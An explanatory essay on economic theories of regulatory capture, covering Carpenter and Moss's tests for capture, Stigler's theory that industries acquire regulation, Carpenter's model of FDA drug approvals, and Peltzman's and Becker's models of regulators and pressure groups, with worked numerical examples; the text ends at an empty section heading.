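# Economic theories of regulatory capture and the mechanisms they identify

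## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Political scientists and economists developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century to explain why agencies charged with restraining businesses often seemed to serve them. The idea has since become common in ordinary political argument. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) cites commentators on both the left and right who blamed capture for the financial crisis of 2007–2009 or the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

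A regulatory agency is a public body with legal authority over some private activity. A legislature usually writes a statute in general terms, and the agency writes the detailed rules, grants or refuses licences, inspects firms and penalises those that break the rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues report in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a 2021 collection of essays, that the United States had 10 federal agencies with 15,000 workers by the 1900s, and 117 agencies with 1.4 million workers by 2019.

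For most of the twentieth century, most economists explained regulation by what later writers call the public-interest theory, which originated with the British economist Cecil Pigou. In this theory, markets sometimes fail: a factory's smoke harms neighbours who receive no compensation, a monopolist overcharges, or a patient cannot tell a safe drug from a dangerous one. A government that cares about welfare then corrects the failure. The theory explains why regulation would be desirable but assumes that officials will want to supply it. Capture theory began as an attack on that assumption, above all in a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. The older theory still has some merit. The Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer points out that neither markets nor courts dealt adequately with polluted air and water,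 and he thinks regulation has more often than not been an efficient response to such failures.

### Why a small industry can outweigh a large public

In economics, a rent is income above what it takes to keep a firm or person in its present activity. A rule that keeps new firms out of a market lets incumbents, the firms already in it, charge more than they otherwise could, and the extra income is a rent.

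Suppose a rule costs ten million customers $5 each a year, and five incumbent firms share the $50 million equally. A customer who wants to oppose the rule has to learn that it exists, work out how it affects prices and find out which politicians support it, which is not worth the effort for $5. The economist Anthony Downs called the choice to stay uninformed in such cases rational ignorance. Each firm has $10 million a year at stake, so it has good reason to study the rule. Even well-informed customers would face the collective-action problem that Mancur Olson described. A successful campaign would benefit every customer, including those who contributed no time or money, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Five firms, by contrast, can agree on a plan and notice if one of them fails to pay its share. Sam Peltzman, in his essay in Lancieri and colleagues, treats these two steps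 as the core of Stigler's reasoning, and the legal scholar Engstrom (2013) likewise traces unequal stakes to the way a policy concentrates or spreads its costs and benefits.

A legislature may fail to notice capture because it cannot watch everything a regulatory agency does. Economists call the agency an agent, which acts on behalf of its political principals, the legislature and the executive. Information is also asymmetric, in that a firm knows its costs and the hazards of its products better than the agency does, and the agency knows them better than the legislature. An official could therefore treat a firm generously and report that its costs were high. *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the field by Dal Bó (2006), uses this three-tier hierarchy to analyse how influence over a regulator works.

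### The definition and its three tests

An industry may have both motive and means to influence its regulator without having done so. Carpenter, a political scientist, and Moss, a historian of economic policy, therefore wanted a definition that evidence could satisfy or fail to satisfy. On their account, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. It can happen in the text of a law or in the way an agency applies it. Anyone who alleges capture should then do three things:

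- specify what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended the move and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter and Moss mention two possible definitions, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, but decline to choose between them. In ProMarket, the publication of a University of Chicago research centre, Carpenter later suggested using statutes that the legislature has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld as a more practical standard. This makes the test usable, but it can miss capture when an industry has shaped the statute itself.

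The FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s shows why capture is difficult to recognise. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's volume, presents it as a case of an agency overcoming industry pressure. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the volume, the political scientist Wallach objects that the drug law the agency relied on would seemingly have forced tobacco off the legal market, since nobody could prove it safe. People with no sympathy for cigarette makers, including every former chief counsel of the FDA, had reason to oppose that. Whether their opposition served the public depends on what the public interest is, which a charge of capture treats as settled.

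At least one textbook example of capture fails the requirement of intent and action. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which then allocated American airwaves, refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Later scholars interpreted this as incumbent stations keeping out competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the historical record and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose more of the spectrum to commercial stations. Broadcasters were split, and some of the strongest support for expansion came from them. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, conclude that there is essentially no evidence of capture in this episode.

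Few cases pass all three tests. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American airline routes, comes closest, but even there they consider the industry's causal role unproven.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the loss from capture, still meet the minimum net benefit that makes a policy worth having, and strong if they fall below that minimum. If a rule yields benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and any positive net benefit is enough, the public still gains 15 when capture destroys 25 of those benefits, but loses 10 when it destroys 50. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. The distinction affects the remedy, because abolishing a weakly captured regulation would leave the public worse off.

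### Bribery, failed lobbying and plain error

Bribery and capture can occur separately. Officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill, took bribes and excessive gifts from companies they regulated. The agency also put energy production first, but Christopher Carrigan, whose study Wallach summarizes, found that elected politicians had given it that priority and that a broad public consensus supported it. The bribes therefore do not explain the policy, although many observers concluded that the industry had captured the agency. An industry can also distort policy by legal means, such as campaign contributions or the prospect of a later job. Moss and Carpenter think such implicit exchanges are much more typical in the United States than outright purchase.

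Failed lobbying meets the test of intent and action, but policy does not change. Established drug companies fought hard against the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, but Congress passed both. Successful lobbying is harder to classify, because a company sometimes wins by having the better argument. In the volume, Susan Webb Yackee infers capture from business's sustained influence on Department of Transportation rules between 2002 and 2005, but Wallach argues that her data would look the same if business had simply been right. Leniency may also reflect the result of an election. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that mine safety enforcement changed with the agency's political leadership and with public attention after accidents, which industry control alone would not predict.

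Government agencies can also harm the public through error, without any company arranging it. Shleifer, in Lancieri and colleagues, gives two examples. He blames the European Union's slow supply of COVID-19 vaccines on a procurement agency that thought its task was to get a low price. The agency got one, but its contracts were so weak that doses went to higher bidders elsewhere. He argues that the FDA paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, after seven cases of blood clotting in seven million doses, because officials suffer severe consequences if a vaccine kills someone but none if delay lets thousands more people catch the disease.

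Mistaken beliefs and interest-group pressure can also combine to shape a policy. The number of fires in the United States fell by 43 percent between 1987 and 2017, while the number of firefighters rose by 54 percent. Shleifer attributes the growth in firefighters to a mistaken belief in the value of sending fire crews to medical emergencies, and its persistence to the firefighters' unions. An organized group can defend a policy that it did nothing to create, so the origin of a rule and its survival may need separate explanations.

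### Entry-blocking and corrosive capture

Stigler and his predecessors mostly had in mind capture in which incumbents obtain licences, quotas or costly requirements that keep new competitors out, so consumers pay higher prices. On this view, the sign of capture is that regulation exists.

Carpenter and Moss add what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get protective rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. Their examples are plausible rather than proven. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the lenders they supervised. Banks have also chosen their markets or legal form to fall under the least demanding regulator. Carpenter and Moss are more hesitant to call it capture when a legislature openly repeals a rule and voters keep re-electing its members than when an agency, acting on its own, lets the same rule decay.

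They believe that corrosive capture is now probably the more common kind. Since the 1970s, much regulation has concerned health, safety and the environment across many industries, and firms have generally fought it. Firms can also unite more easily against a safety rule, because removing it saves them all money, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others. Repeal may fix severe entry-blocking capture, but it would remove whatever protection remains under corrosive capture. Severe corrosive capture may instead require a new agency or statute.

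### A neutral regulator that favours established firms

Large, old firms often do better with regulators than small, new ones. Mary Olson's study of drugs the FDA approved between 1990 and 1992 found shorter approval times for firms with more employees and more past applications. This pattern looks like entry-blocking capture. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a mathematical model to test whether it could arise without capture.

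The agency in the model has to decide when to stop reviewing a drug and approve it. It cares about its reputation for protecting patients, and a later recall would not repair the damage from a bad approval, so approval is in effect irreversible. During the review the agency watches harm accumulate in clinical trials:

*X(t) = μt + σz(t)*

Here *X(t)* is the harm observed by time *t*, *μ* is the drug's true danger, *z(t)* is random noise and *σ* sets how strong the noise is. The agency starts with a general expectation about drugs, whose variance is *s*, and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Its remaining uncertainty about the danger is

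*S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)*

which shrinks as the review goes on. With complete knowledge, the agency would approve any drug for which *μ* is less than *δA*, where *A* is the political benefit of approval and *δ* is the rate at which the agency discounts the future. Short of that it demands a margin of safety, since waiting brings more information. The margin is wide while uncertainty is great and narrows as uncertainty falls, and approval comes when the estimated danger drops to the current threshold.

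Carpenter then lets firms differ in how carefully they make drugs. A drug's danger becomes *μ + ξ*, where *ξ* is specific to the firm, and the agency learns about *ξ* from the firm's earlier products. The variance of the agency's estimate of *ξ* is 1 for a newcomer and 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, for a firm with four approved drugs and none under review. The agency has less left to learn about the established firm, so it can decide on that firm's next drug sooner. Although no firm in this part of the model has any political influence, among drugs that eventually win approval, those from familiar firms are approved faster on average, even when the firms are equally safe. Up to a point, this holds even for a familiar firm with a worse-than-average safety record.

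Pressure from patients also favours the first company to enter a market. Patients without a treatment press the agency for quick approval, and Carpenter assumes that they stop once they have one. If a disease has 100,000 sufferers and each new drug cures 40 percent of the people still untreated, the first drug cures 40,000, the second 24,000 and the third 14,400, so the pressure to approve falls with each drug. The first entrant therefore gets the quickest review, often even if later drugs are somewhat better. This benefits large companies, which tend to be first into new markets.

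The model has limits, most of which Carpenter states himself. It assumes that firms submit drugs at a constant rate however strict the agency is, and that the agency never loses knowledge, whereas real agencies lose it when staff leave. The model also does not show that the FDA is free of industry influence. When Carpenter gives firms political weight in the model, the advantage of early entry grows. According to Wallach, Carpenter's later work on the agency rejects the entry-blocking account, but he has some sympathy for the idea that the FDA's dependence on fees from drug companies led to hurried reviews.

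### Why "who benefits" does not settle the matter

Stigler wrote in 1975 that the announced goals of a policy may mislead, and that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." Carpenter's model is a counterexample, because in it regulation protects established firms without anyone intending it to. An observed advantage is evidence of capture only to the extent that it would have been less likely without capture. If an honest regulator who learns from experience would produce nearly the same advantage, it is very weak evidence of capture. A better test would compare firms that have equal experience before the agency but unequal political influence.

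The economist Roger Noll had a more general objection, which Carpenter and Moss quote with approval. All regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners with an organization behind them is almost certain to find some, and finding them doesn't test the theory. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with the American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had paid to comply with it, and he presumed that they now valued it as a barrier to new competitors. He may have been right, but the standard could equally have survived because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because the public liked it. The firms' silence is consistent with all three explanations.

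### Whether to retire the word

In 2014 Carpenter and Moss defended the term "capture" against Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, who had suggested dropping it because the agencies that inspired it, which controlled entry to single industries, had largely been replaced by others. By 2021, in his essay in Lancieri and colleagues, Carpenter was complaining that the word had become "too sexy" and that critics used it whenever a policy disappointed them. He thinks it now covers so many mechanisms that it has lost much of its meaning, and he would rather study the corrosion of regulation without it. Wallach adds the political worry that someone who calls an agency captured no longer has to show why its policy is bad, and can dismiss the policy's defenders as tools of the industry.

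One objection to a strict test for capture is that it misses real influence. Carpenter and Moss concede that their requirement of intent may miss cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. James Kwak, a legal scholar, uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators coming to share an industry's outlook through status and social ties, and he recognizes that this may not meet the test. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, shows how an agency that depends on firms for technical knowledge can end up favouring them while sincerely pursuing the public interest. Either kind of influence could harm the public as much as a bribe would, without leaving a record that anyone intended it.

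That objection has force, particularly because the best evidence of intent is usually in the files of the firms concerned. It justifies looking for influence where nobody has proved capture, but not inferring capture from the results, since McCarty's regulator, like Carpenter's, would produce results that favour industry without having been captured.

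## Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treats regulation as a product that industries demand and politicians supply. Its central thesis is that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. Economists had complained for years that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated American railroads and trucking, favoured the railroads. Stigler thought this complaint made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He regarded burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions that the same theory could explain.

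### What an industry can want from the state

Stigler's first premise is that the state can coerce. It can take money through taxation, and it can dictate what firms and households do without their consent, which no private company can lawfully do. An industry can use this power to raise its profits in four main ways:

- It can get a direct subsidy. American airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments up to 1968, even if they carried no mail.
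- It can have the state keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since 1938.
- It can get help against substitutes for its product and support for complements, the things people use along with it. Butter producers would like less margarine and more bread.
- It can have the state fix prices. A licensed trucking firm could always add more trucks, so limiting the number of firms did not by itself keep rates high.

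Stigler expected most industries to prefer control of entry to cash, because a cash subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it. Only an industry that newcomers were slow to enter would prefer the money. His example was the American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. National defence, the official reason for the quotas, could not explain the choice, since a tariff would also have restricted imports and would have left the profits with the Treasury. This is one of the more useful parts of the theory, because it predicts the form a favour will take as well as who will receive it.

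However, an industry does not get everything it wants. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to get more than their share of the benefits. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. Regulatory procedure is also slow and expensive, and it gives outsiders a say, such as towns that want to keep an unprofitable railway line. Some trades would gain little from regulation. Stigler's example was domestic service, where the state would struggle to stop anyone from taking a job.

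### Why politicians supply it

A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can provide both. It can contribute money, raise funds, employ party workers and pay for campaigns that rally supporters and divide opponents. Stigler also suspected that legislative leaders received much of their reward outside politics. He thought this might explain why so many politicians were lawyers, since a company can hire a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician. Competition between parties limits what they can demand from an industry, because a party that demands too much may lose office to one that demands less.

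Voters have much less control over any single policy than shoppers have over a purchase. A traveller chooses between train and plane for each journey, but a voter chooses a representative who will decide hundreds of questions over several years. If the representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to replace him. Most of the people he has protected from oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards will not notice, so he cannot rely on them to keep him in office.

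The earlier example of a rule that costs ten million consumers $5 each helps show why they do not notice. Suppose now that $5 is the cost over the rule's whole life, and that the five firms gain only $8 million each, or $40 million of the $50 million that consumers lose. The other $10 million is a deadweight loss, value that the rule destroys rather than transfers. It arises because some consumers stop buying at the higher price and lose what they would have gained from the purchase, which no firm receives.

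Suppose a consumer would save $5 if the rule were stopped, but learning about it takes $20 worth of her time. She would lose $15 even if she stopped the rule single-handedly, and if her chance of changing the outcome is one in a million, her expected gain from spending that time is only $0.000005. Now suppose that each of five firms would gain $8 million from the rule, and that a lobbying campaign costs $5 million, or $1 million each. A firm should contribute if its share raises the chance of success by more than one in eight. Even if the other four refused to pay, one firm could fund the whole campaign and come out $3 million ahead if it succeeded.

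In principle, the consumers could buy the firms off. If each paid $4.50, the firms would receive $45 million, which is $5 million more than the rule is worth to them, and the consumers together would save $5 million. Stigler noted in a footnote that if such compensation could be arranged, an industry could not obtain a wasteful rule even with a majority of the votes. In practice, someone would have to collect $4.50 from each of ten million people, all of whom would benefit whether or not they paid.

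Stigler was less confident about how groups organize than later summaries of his theory suggest. He wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour, and he called it only a plausible conjecture that more concentrated industries could invest more in getting legislation. He expected the smallest industries to be shut out unless they had a special advantage, such as being concentrated in a thinly populated district.

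### The evidence from trucks, licences and electricity

Stigler's best statistical evidence concerned American states' weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly on short journeys, so he expected railroads to press for low limits where their average haul was short. He expected farmers to want high limits where they owned many trucks, and the public to tolerate heavier trucks where the roads were good. He tested these predictions with regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome when the others are held constant.

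The results for four-wheel trucks in 48 states fitted all three expectations, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits. Each additional 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the factors accounted for only a quarter of the variation, and the effect of road quality was not statistically significant, although Stigler's text describes all three factors as significant. Texas and Louisiana provided more direct evidence. Both states limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

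The public-interest theory can explain much of the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, repeat Daniel Carpenter's suggestion that states with long rail hauls may have been less densely populated. Heavy trucks would endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might also have set a higher limit. The Texas and Louisiana rules are harder to explain this way. But even if the railroads did obtain the weight limits, those limits restricted truckers. This supports Stigler's broader claim that industries use the state against substitutes, but it is not an example of an industry acquiring its own regulation.

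The evidence on occupational licensing is weaker. Stigler recorded the year each state first regulated entry into 11 occupations, including those of barbers, lawyers and embalmers. He expected earlier licensing where an occupation was larger, since it had more votes, and where more of its members lived in big cities, since they could organize more easily. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. Many of the other 13 were in the opposite direction. Stigler called the results "not robust" and blamed crude data. For example, he used the number of barbers in each state in 1930, although 14 states already licensed barbers by 1910.

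Stigler also compared ten licensed professions with seven unlicensed ones in 1960. The licensed professions had higher average incomes, $8,741 against $5,768, and their members worked less often for businesses, which would have had reason to oppose licensing. But licensing may have raised those incomes, and across professions neither size nor urban concentration was related to licensing. Carrigan and Coglianese add that states may have licensed occupations first where customers most needed protection from bad practitioners, and that need could also have been greatest in cities and where many people used the service.

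Stigler's interest in regulation began with an earlier study of electricity prices, *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), written with Friedland. They compared prices in American states in the early 1920s, when about a third of the states did not yet regulate electric utilities. After adjusting for income, urbanization, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power, they found that prices in regulated and unregulated states differed by less than 5 percent. The result was startling because most economists had assumed, without checking, that regulation kept electricity prices well below what a monopolist would charge.

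The finding was also partly a mistake. Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, reported in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that the two researchers had miscoded the variable for regulation and used the wrong kind of logarithm. When he corrected these errors and reran the main calculations on the original data, regulation appeared to have cut prices by about a fourth and raised output by over half, though the estimate was still too imprecise to rule out no effect. So the study does not show that regulation failed consumers, and the corrected estimate suggests that regulation helped them considerably. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, used data over time and reached a conclusion closer to Stigler's. They treated regulation as both a response to prices and a cause of them, and found that regulators tended to act when falling prices were hurting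 producers.

Other economists' studies supported Stigler's theory better than his own did. Peltzman describes a 1972 survey by Jordan, which found that regulation had little effect on industries that were already monopolies but raised prices and reduced output in industries that would otherwise have been competitive, especially transport. Both results would make sense if regulation protects producers. In the early 1960s Stigler himself had believed that regulation mostly achieved nothing, and he gave up this view slowly. Peltzman, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, recalls finding as a doctoral student that federal deposit insurance had greatly reduced the number of new banks. Stigler told him to come back in six months "with the right answer." By 1971 Stigler was citing Peltzman's estimate of a 60 percent reduction as evidence for his own theory.

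### Which groups should win?

Richard Posner considered Stigler's theory the most promising one available. He thought the public-interest theory was worse because regulation was no more common in industries with monopolies or harmful side effects than in others, and because nobody had explained how a public wish for efficient policy would turn into legislation. But Posner (1974) also argued in *Theories of Economic Regulation* that Stigler's theory could not predict which industries would obtain regulation.

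He objects to the premise that small groups win because they organize more easily. A handful of firms can cooperate to lobby, but they can also fix prices privately, so they need regulation less. Farmers, barbers and textile manufacturers are too numerous to fix prices among themselves, so they have more to gain from regulation, and they also have more votes. Stigler relied on both ideas, since he expected concentrated industries to lobby more effectively and large occupations to win licences earlier. Unless we know the group size at which the difficulty of organizing outweighs the advantages of numbers, the theory can explain either a small group's success or a large one's.

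Free riding does not settle the question either. Posner points out that 10,000 firms contributing $1 each raise the same $10,000 as ten firms contributing $1,000 each. Members of a large group may also want to take part because they disagree about what form regulation should take and would have no say if they stayed out.

Posner once thought car manufacturing was a clear test of the theory, because the industry had few firms and many employees who vote. Under the theory, it should have been very successful at winning favourable regulation, yet it failed to prevent safety and emission controls. A defender of the theory could reply that so few firms had little need of favourable regulation. Posner concluded that economists had a list of relevant factors but no theory that could clearly fail a test. He also doubted that interest groups could explain everything, since a society that knows about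 their influence may set up institutions, such as independent courts, to resist it.

### The birth of regulation and its later operation

Stigler's words "as a rule" have attracted the most criticism. Cary Coglianese, in Lancieri and colleagues, says that they overstate the case and that the statistical work behind them consists of very basic regressions, with no checks on whether the results hold up under other assumptions. He also objects that Stigler treats "the industry" as a single body, although firms within it often want different things. For example, the oil quotas Stigler discusses favoured small refineries over large ones. Coglianese adds that Stigler does not separate legislators from the agencies they create. However, Stigler also wrote that large industries do not always get what they want, and that other industries can defend themselves.

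The most damaging objection to Stigler's theory is that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as Peltzman says. They opposed the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the 1930s and the environmental and safety rules of the 1970s. Carpenter makes the same point about large companies that fought environmental rules at great expense, although the rules gave them some advantage over smaller competitors. Some industries, however, do seem to have wanted regulation from the start, as the historian Gabriel Kolko argued about the railroads.

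Peltzman therefore separates the creation of regulation from its later operation. Companies learn over many years how to deal with existing institutions, and new ones make much of that knowledge worthless, so companies have a reason to oppose a new agency even if they might eventually do well under it. Once the agency exists, they have to deal with it and usually come to play a prominent part in its work. A scandal or an election may briefly interest millions of people in creating a regulator, but few will follow its decisions on rates and licences ten years later, since a consumer who would not spend $20 to learn about one rule has even less reason to follow a hundred.

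Stigler's reasoning about unequal stakes explains how agencies operate more convincingly than why they are created. Even in an agency's operation, the industry may not get everything it wants. Peltzman's model, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), has regulators weigh the opposition that a favour provokes, and Stigler came to accept that they serve other groups as well as producers. His advice to reformers does not depend on regulators serving only producers. He thought it useless to preach to the ICC's commissioners. He argued that to get a different commission, reformers would have to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for their services to the carriers.

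## Peltzman and Becker: regulators balancing several groups

Stigler explained why an industry usually benefits from regulation, but his theory gave no way to calculate how much. Sam Peltzman supplied one in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, the regulator wants political support, whether from producers or consumers. Favouring one group loses some support from another, so the regulator gives no group everything it wants.

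Peltzman begins with the size of the winning group. Suppose a regulator can transfer $1 million. If 1,000 people share it, each gets $1,000, and most will notice and be grateful. If a million people share it, each gets $1, which is unlikely to change anyone's vote. A larger group has more votes to offer, but each member gains less and the group costs more to organize. The regulator therefore adds beneficiaries only until the support of one more person no longer makes up for the weaker support of the rest. This partly answers Posner, who complained that Stigler's theory could explain the success of either a small group or a large one. Peltzman's model explains why a group of intermediate size should do best, but finding that size requires knowing how people's support changes with the money they receive.

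### The price a regulator would choose

The best-known part of the model concerns a regulator who sets the price in a single industry. The regulator's political support is *M(p, π)*, where *p* is the price and *π* is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because buyers object, and rises with profit, because the industry rewards the regulator. Profit grows as the price rises towards the monopoly price, which is the most profitable one, and shrinks beyond it because too many buyers leave.

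At the price that gives the regulator the most support, a very small change in price makes no difference to support. Economists call this the first-order condition:

*∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = 0*

The first term is the support the regulator loses directly when the price rises by a dollar. The second is the support gained through the industry's profit, which equals the support from an extra dollar of profit multiplied by the extra profit from a one-dollar price increase.

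At the monopoly price, *dπ/dp* is zero because profit is at its maximum. The remaining first term is negative, so the regulator gains support by cutting the price. At the competitive price, which just covers costs, a small increase gives producers almost as much as it takes from consumers. The regulator will therefore raise the price if a dollar for producers brings more support than a dollar for consumers. If both conditions hold, the chosen price lies between the competitive and monopoly levels.

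Suppose that buyers want *100 − p* units at price *p*, and that each unit costs $20 to make. Profit is then *(p − 20)(100 − p)*. Consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they actually pay, is *(100 − p)²/2*. If the regulator gets twice as much support from a dollar of profit as from a dollar of consumer surplus, then

*M = 2(p − 20)(100 − p) + (100 − p)²/2*

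*dM/dp = 140 − 3p*

Support is greatest at a price of about $46.70, between the competitive price of $20 and the monopoly price of $60. Profit at that price is $1,422, or 89 percent of the $1,600 a monopolist would earn.

The regulator settles on a price between the two extremes because a small move away from either one is worthwhile. Cutting the price from $60 to $59 costs the firm only $1 of profit and gives consumers $40.50. Raising it from $20 to $21 gives the firm $79 and costs consumers $79.50, which is a net gain for a regulator who gives profit twice the weight of consumer benefits.

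The outcome depends on the weight that the regulator gives to profit:

| Weight on profit | Price | Share of monopoly profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | 0% | $3,200 |
| 1.5 | $40.00 | 75% | $1,800 |
| 2 | $46.70 | 89% | $1,422 |
| 3 | $52.00 | 96% | $1,152 |
| 10 | $57.90 | 99.7% | $886 |

A modest political advantage gives the industry most of the monopoly profit. With a weight of 1.5, the price is halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, but the firm receives three-quarters of monopoly profit. Going from $46.70 to $60 would add $178 to profit and cost consumers $622. Refusing an industry's last few requests therefore costs it little, so such refusals are weak evidence that the regulator is independent.

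### What the model predicts

The model helps to explain which industries governments regulate. A regulator gains most support where the unregulated price is far from the price that maximizes support. In the example, support is 3,200 at the competitive price, 4,000 at the monopoly price and about 4,267 at the regulator's preferred price. Regulating a competitive industry would raise support by about 1,067, and regulating a monopoly by about 267. If a few large firms were already charging $45, regulation would raise support by only about 4. Peltzman therefore expected regulation in naturally competitive industries, where producers would gain from it, and in natural monopolies, where consumers would.

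American experience broadly fits Peltzman's model. Governments long controlled prices or entry in electricity and telephones, which were close to monopolies, and in trucking, taxis and farming, which would otherwise have been very competitive. Steel and cars, each with a few large producers, were mostly free of permanent price control. The public-interest theory also explains the control of monopolies, but it explains the control of trucking and taxis less well. Unlike Stigler's simpler account, Peltzman's model also allows for regulators who lower prices. The corrected figures from Stigler and Friedland's electricity study suggest that state commissions did so.

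Another prediction is that regulators will favor cross-subsidies, in which some customers pay more than their service costs so that others can pay less. A bus company might have one passenger in town, who costs $20 to serve, and one in a remote village, who costs $60, so it must collect $80 in total. If each passenger's opposition equals the square of the fare, charging each the cost of their own trip produces opposition of 400 + 3,600 = 4,000. Charging each $40 produces 1,600 + 1,600 = 3,200. The regulator therefore prefers the uniform fare, and the town passenger pays $20 towards the villager's journey. An industry that wanted only profit would have no reason to serve the village at a loss, so widespread cross-subsidies are evidence against the idea that regulation serves the industry alone.

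This result depends on opposition growing more than proportionately as prices rise. In the earlier example it doesn't, because people buy less as the price goes up, so each one-dollar increase hurts them less than the last.

Peltzman also expected regulators to protect producers more in slumps and consumers more in booms. Suppose a recession reduces demand to *80 − p*. With a weight of 2 on profit, the regulator would cut the price from $46.70 to $40. But if a firm whose profits have fallen fights harder for each remaining dollar, the weight might rise to 3, and the price would fall only to $44. Because consumers share the loss, regulated firms should also be less risky for their shareholders. Congress brought trucking and airlines under federal control during the Great Depression, which is consistent with the model. The deregulation of both industries after the troubled 1970s is harder to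 reconcile with it, and Peltzman returned to the issue in a 1989 assessment of the theory.

### Becker's contest between pressure groups

In Peltzman's model, a single official weighs the groups against each other. The Chicago economist Gary Becker models the contest between the groups directly, without an official, in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). In the simplest version of his model, one group seeks a subsidy and another pays the tax that finances it. Both spend money and effort on pressure, such as lobbying, advertising and campaign contributions. The size of the subsidy depends on how much pressure each side produces, and each keeps spending until another dollar spent on pressure would bring its members no more than a dollar.

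Free riding makes a group less efficient at producing pressure, but the outcome depends on how the group compares with its opponents. A badly organized industry can still win if its opponents are even worse organized. As in Stigler's theory, a small group has an advantage when many people share the cost of its subsidy.

Becker's most distinctive argument concerns deadweight loss, which makes the losers' losses larger than the winners' gains. The gap usually widens as the transfer grows. The same example shows how quickly this can happen:

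| Rise in price | Firm gains | Consumers lose | Consumers' loss per dollar gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 to $30 | $700 | $750 | $1.07 |
| $30 to $40 | $500 | $650 | $1.30 |
| $40 to $50 | $300 | $550 | $1.83 |
| $50 to $60 | $100 | $450 | $4.50 |

The two sides have almost equal amounts at stake in the first step. In the last, the firm would spend at most $100 lobbying for it, while organized consumers would spend up to $450 to stop it. A rising deadweight loss therefore discourages the winners and strengthens the losers' resistance, which limits the size of the transfer even if no politician cares about efficiency.

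A policy with a low deadweight loss therefore has a political advantage over a wasteful one. If two policies would give farmers the same income, taxpayers can be expected to oppose the cheaper one less. A policy that corrects a market failure has an even larger advantage. If a limit on smoke is worth $100 to a factory's neighbours and costs the factory $60, the neighbours can afford to outspend it. Becker concludes that the same contest can produce both useful regulation and favours for the powerful, which economists had explained with rival theories.

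Becker and Mulligan suggest in *Accounting for the Growth of Government* that more efficient taxes and spending may have contributed to the state's growth in the twentieth century. A tax that does less damage provokes less resistance, so the groups that benefit from public spending can obtain more of it.

Becker takes the competing groups as given, which leaves a large gap in his argument. Consumers who each lose $5 to a rule have no organization through which to apply pressure, and a loss of $6 would not give them one. Waste strengthens resistance mainly where the losers are already organized, as large companies that ship freight by rail may be. So the contest may be fairly efficient between two industries but very inefficient between an industry and the public.

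Becker's theory also risks circular reasoning. The oil quotas Stigler described cost consumers about twice what they were worth to the industry, so under Becker's theory, the industry should have received cash instead. A defender could argue, as Stigler did, that cash attracts newcomers, or that the taxes to pay for it would have done damage of their own. Both replies are reasonable, but someone who always finds such a drawback after the event can call any surviving policy efficient.

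Few economists had tested whether groups compete in this way when Ando's *Do interest groups compete?* examined the pressure that groups put on the US government over additions to its list of endangered species. The groups responded to the costs and benefits of a listing, as Becker's theory requires. But the data did not support the idea that pressure from one side changed the amount of pressure from the other. This weakens the claim that the two sides react to each other. It weakens the argument about deadweight loss less, because that argument requires only that groups fight harder when they have more at stake.

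### Politicians who threaten in order to be paid

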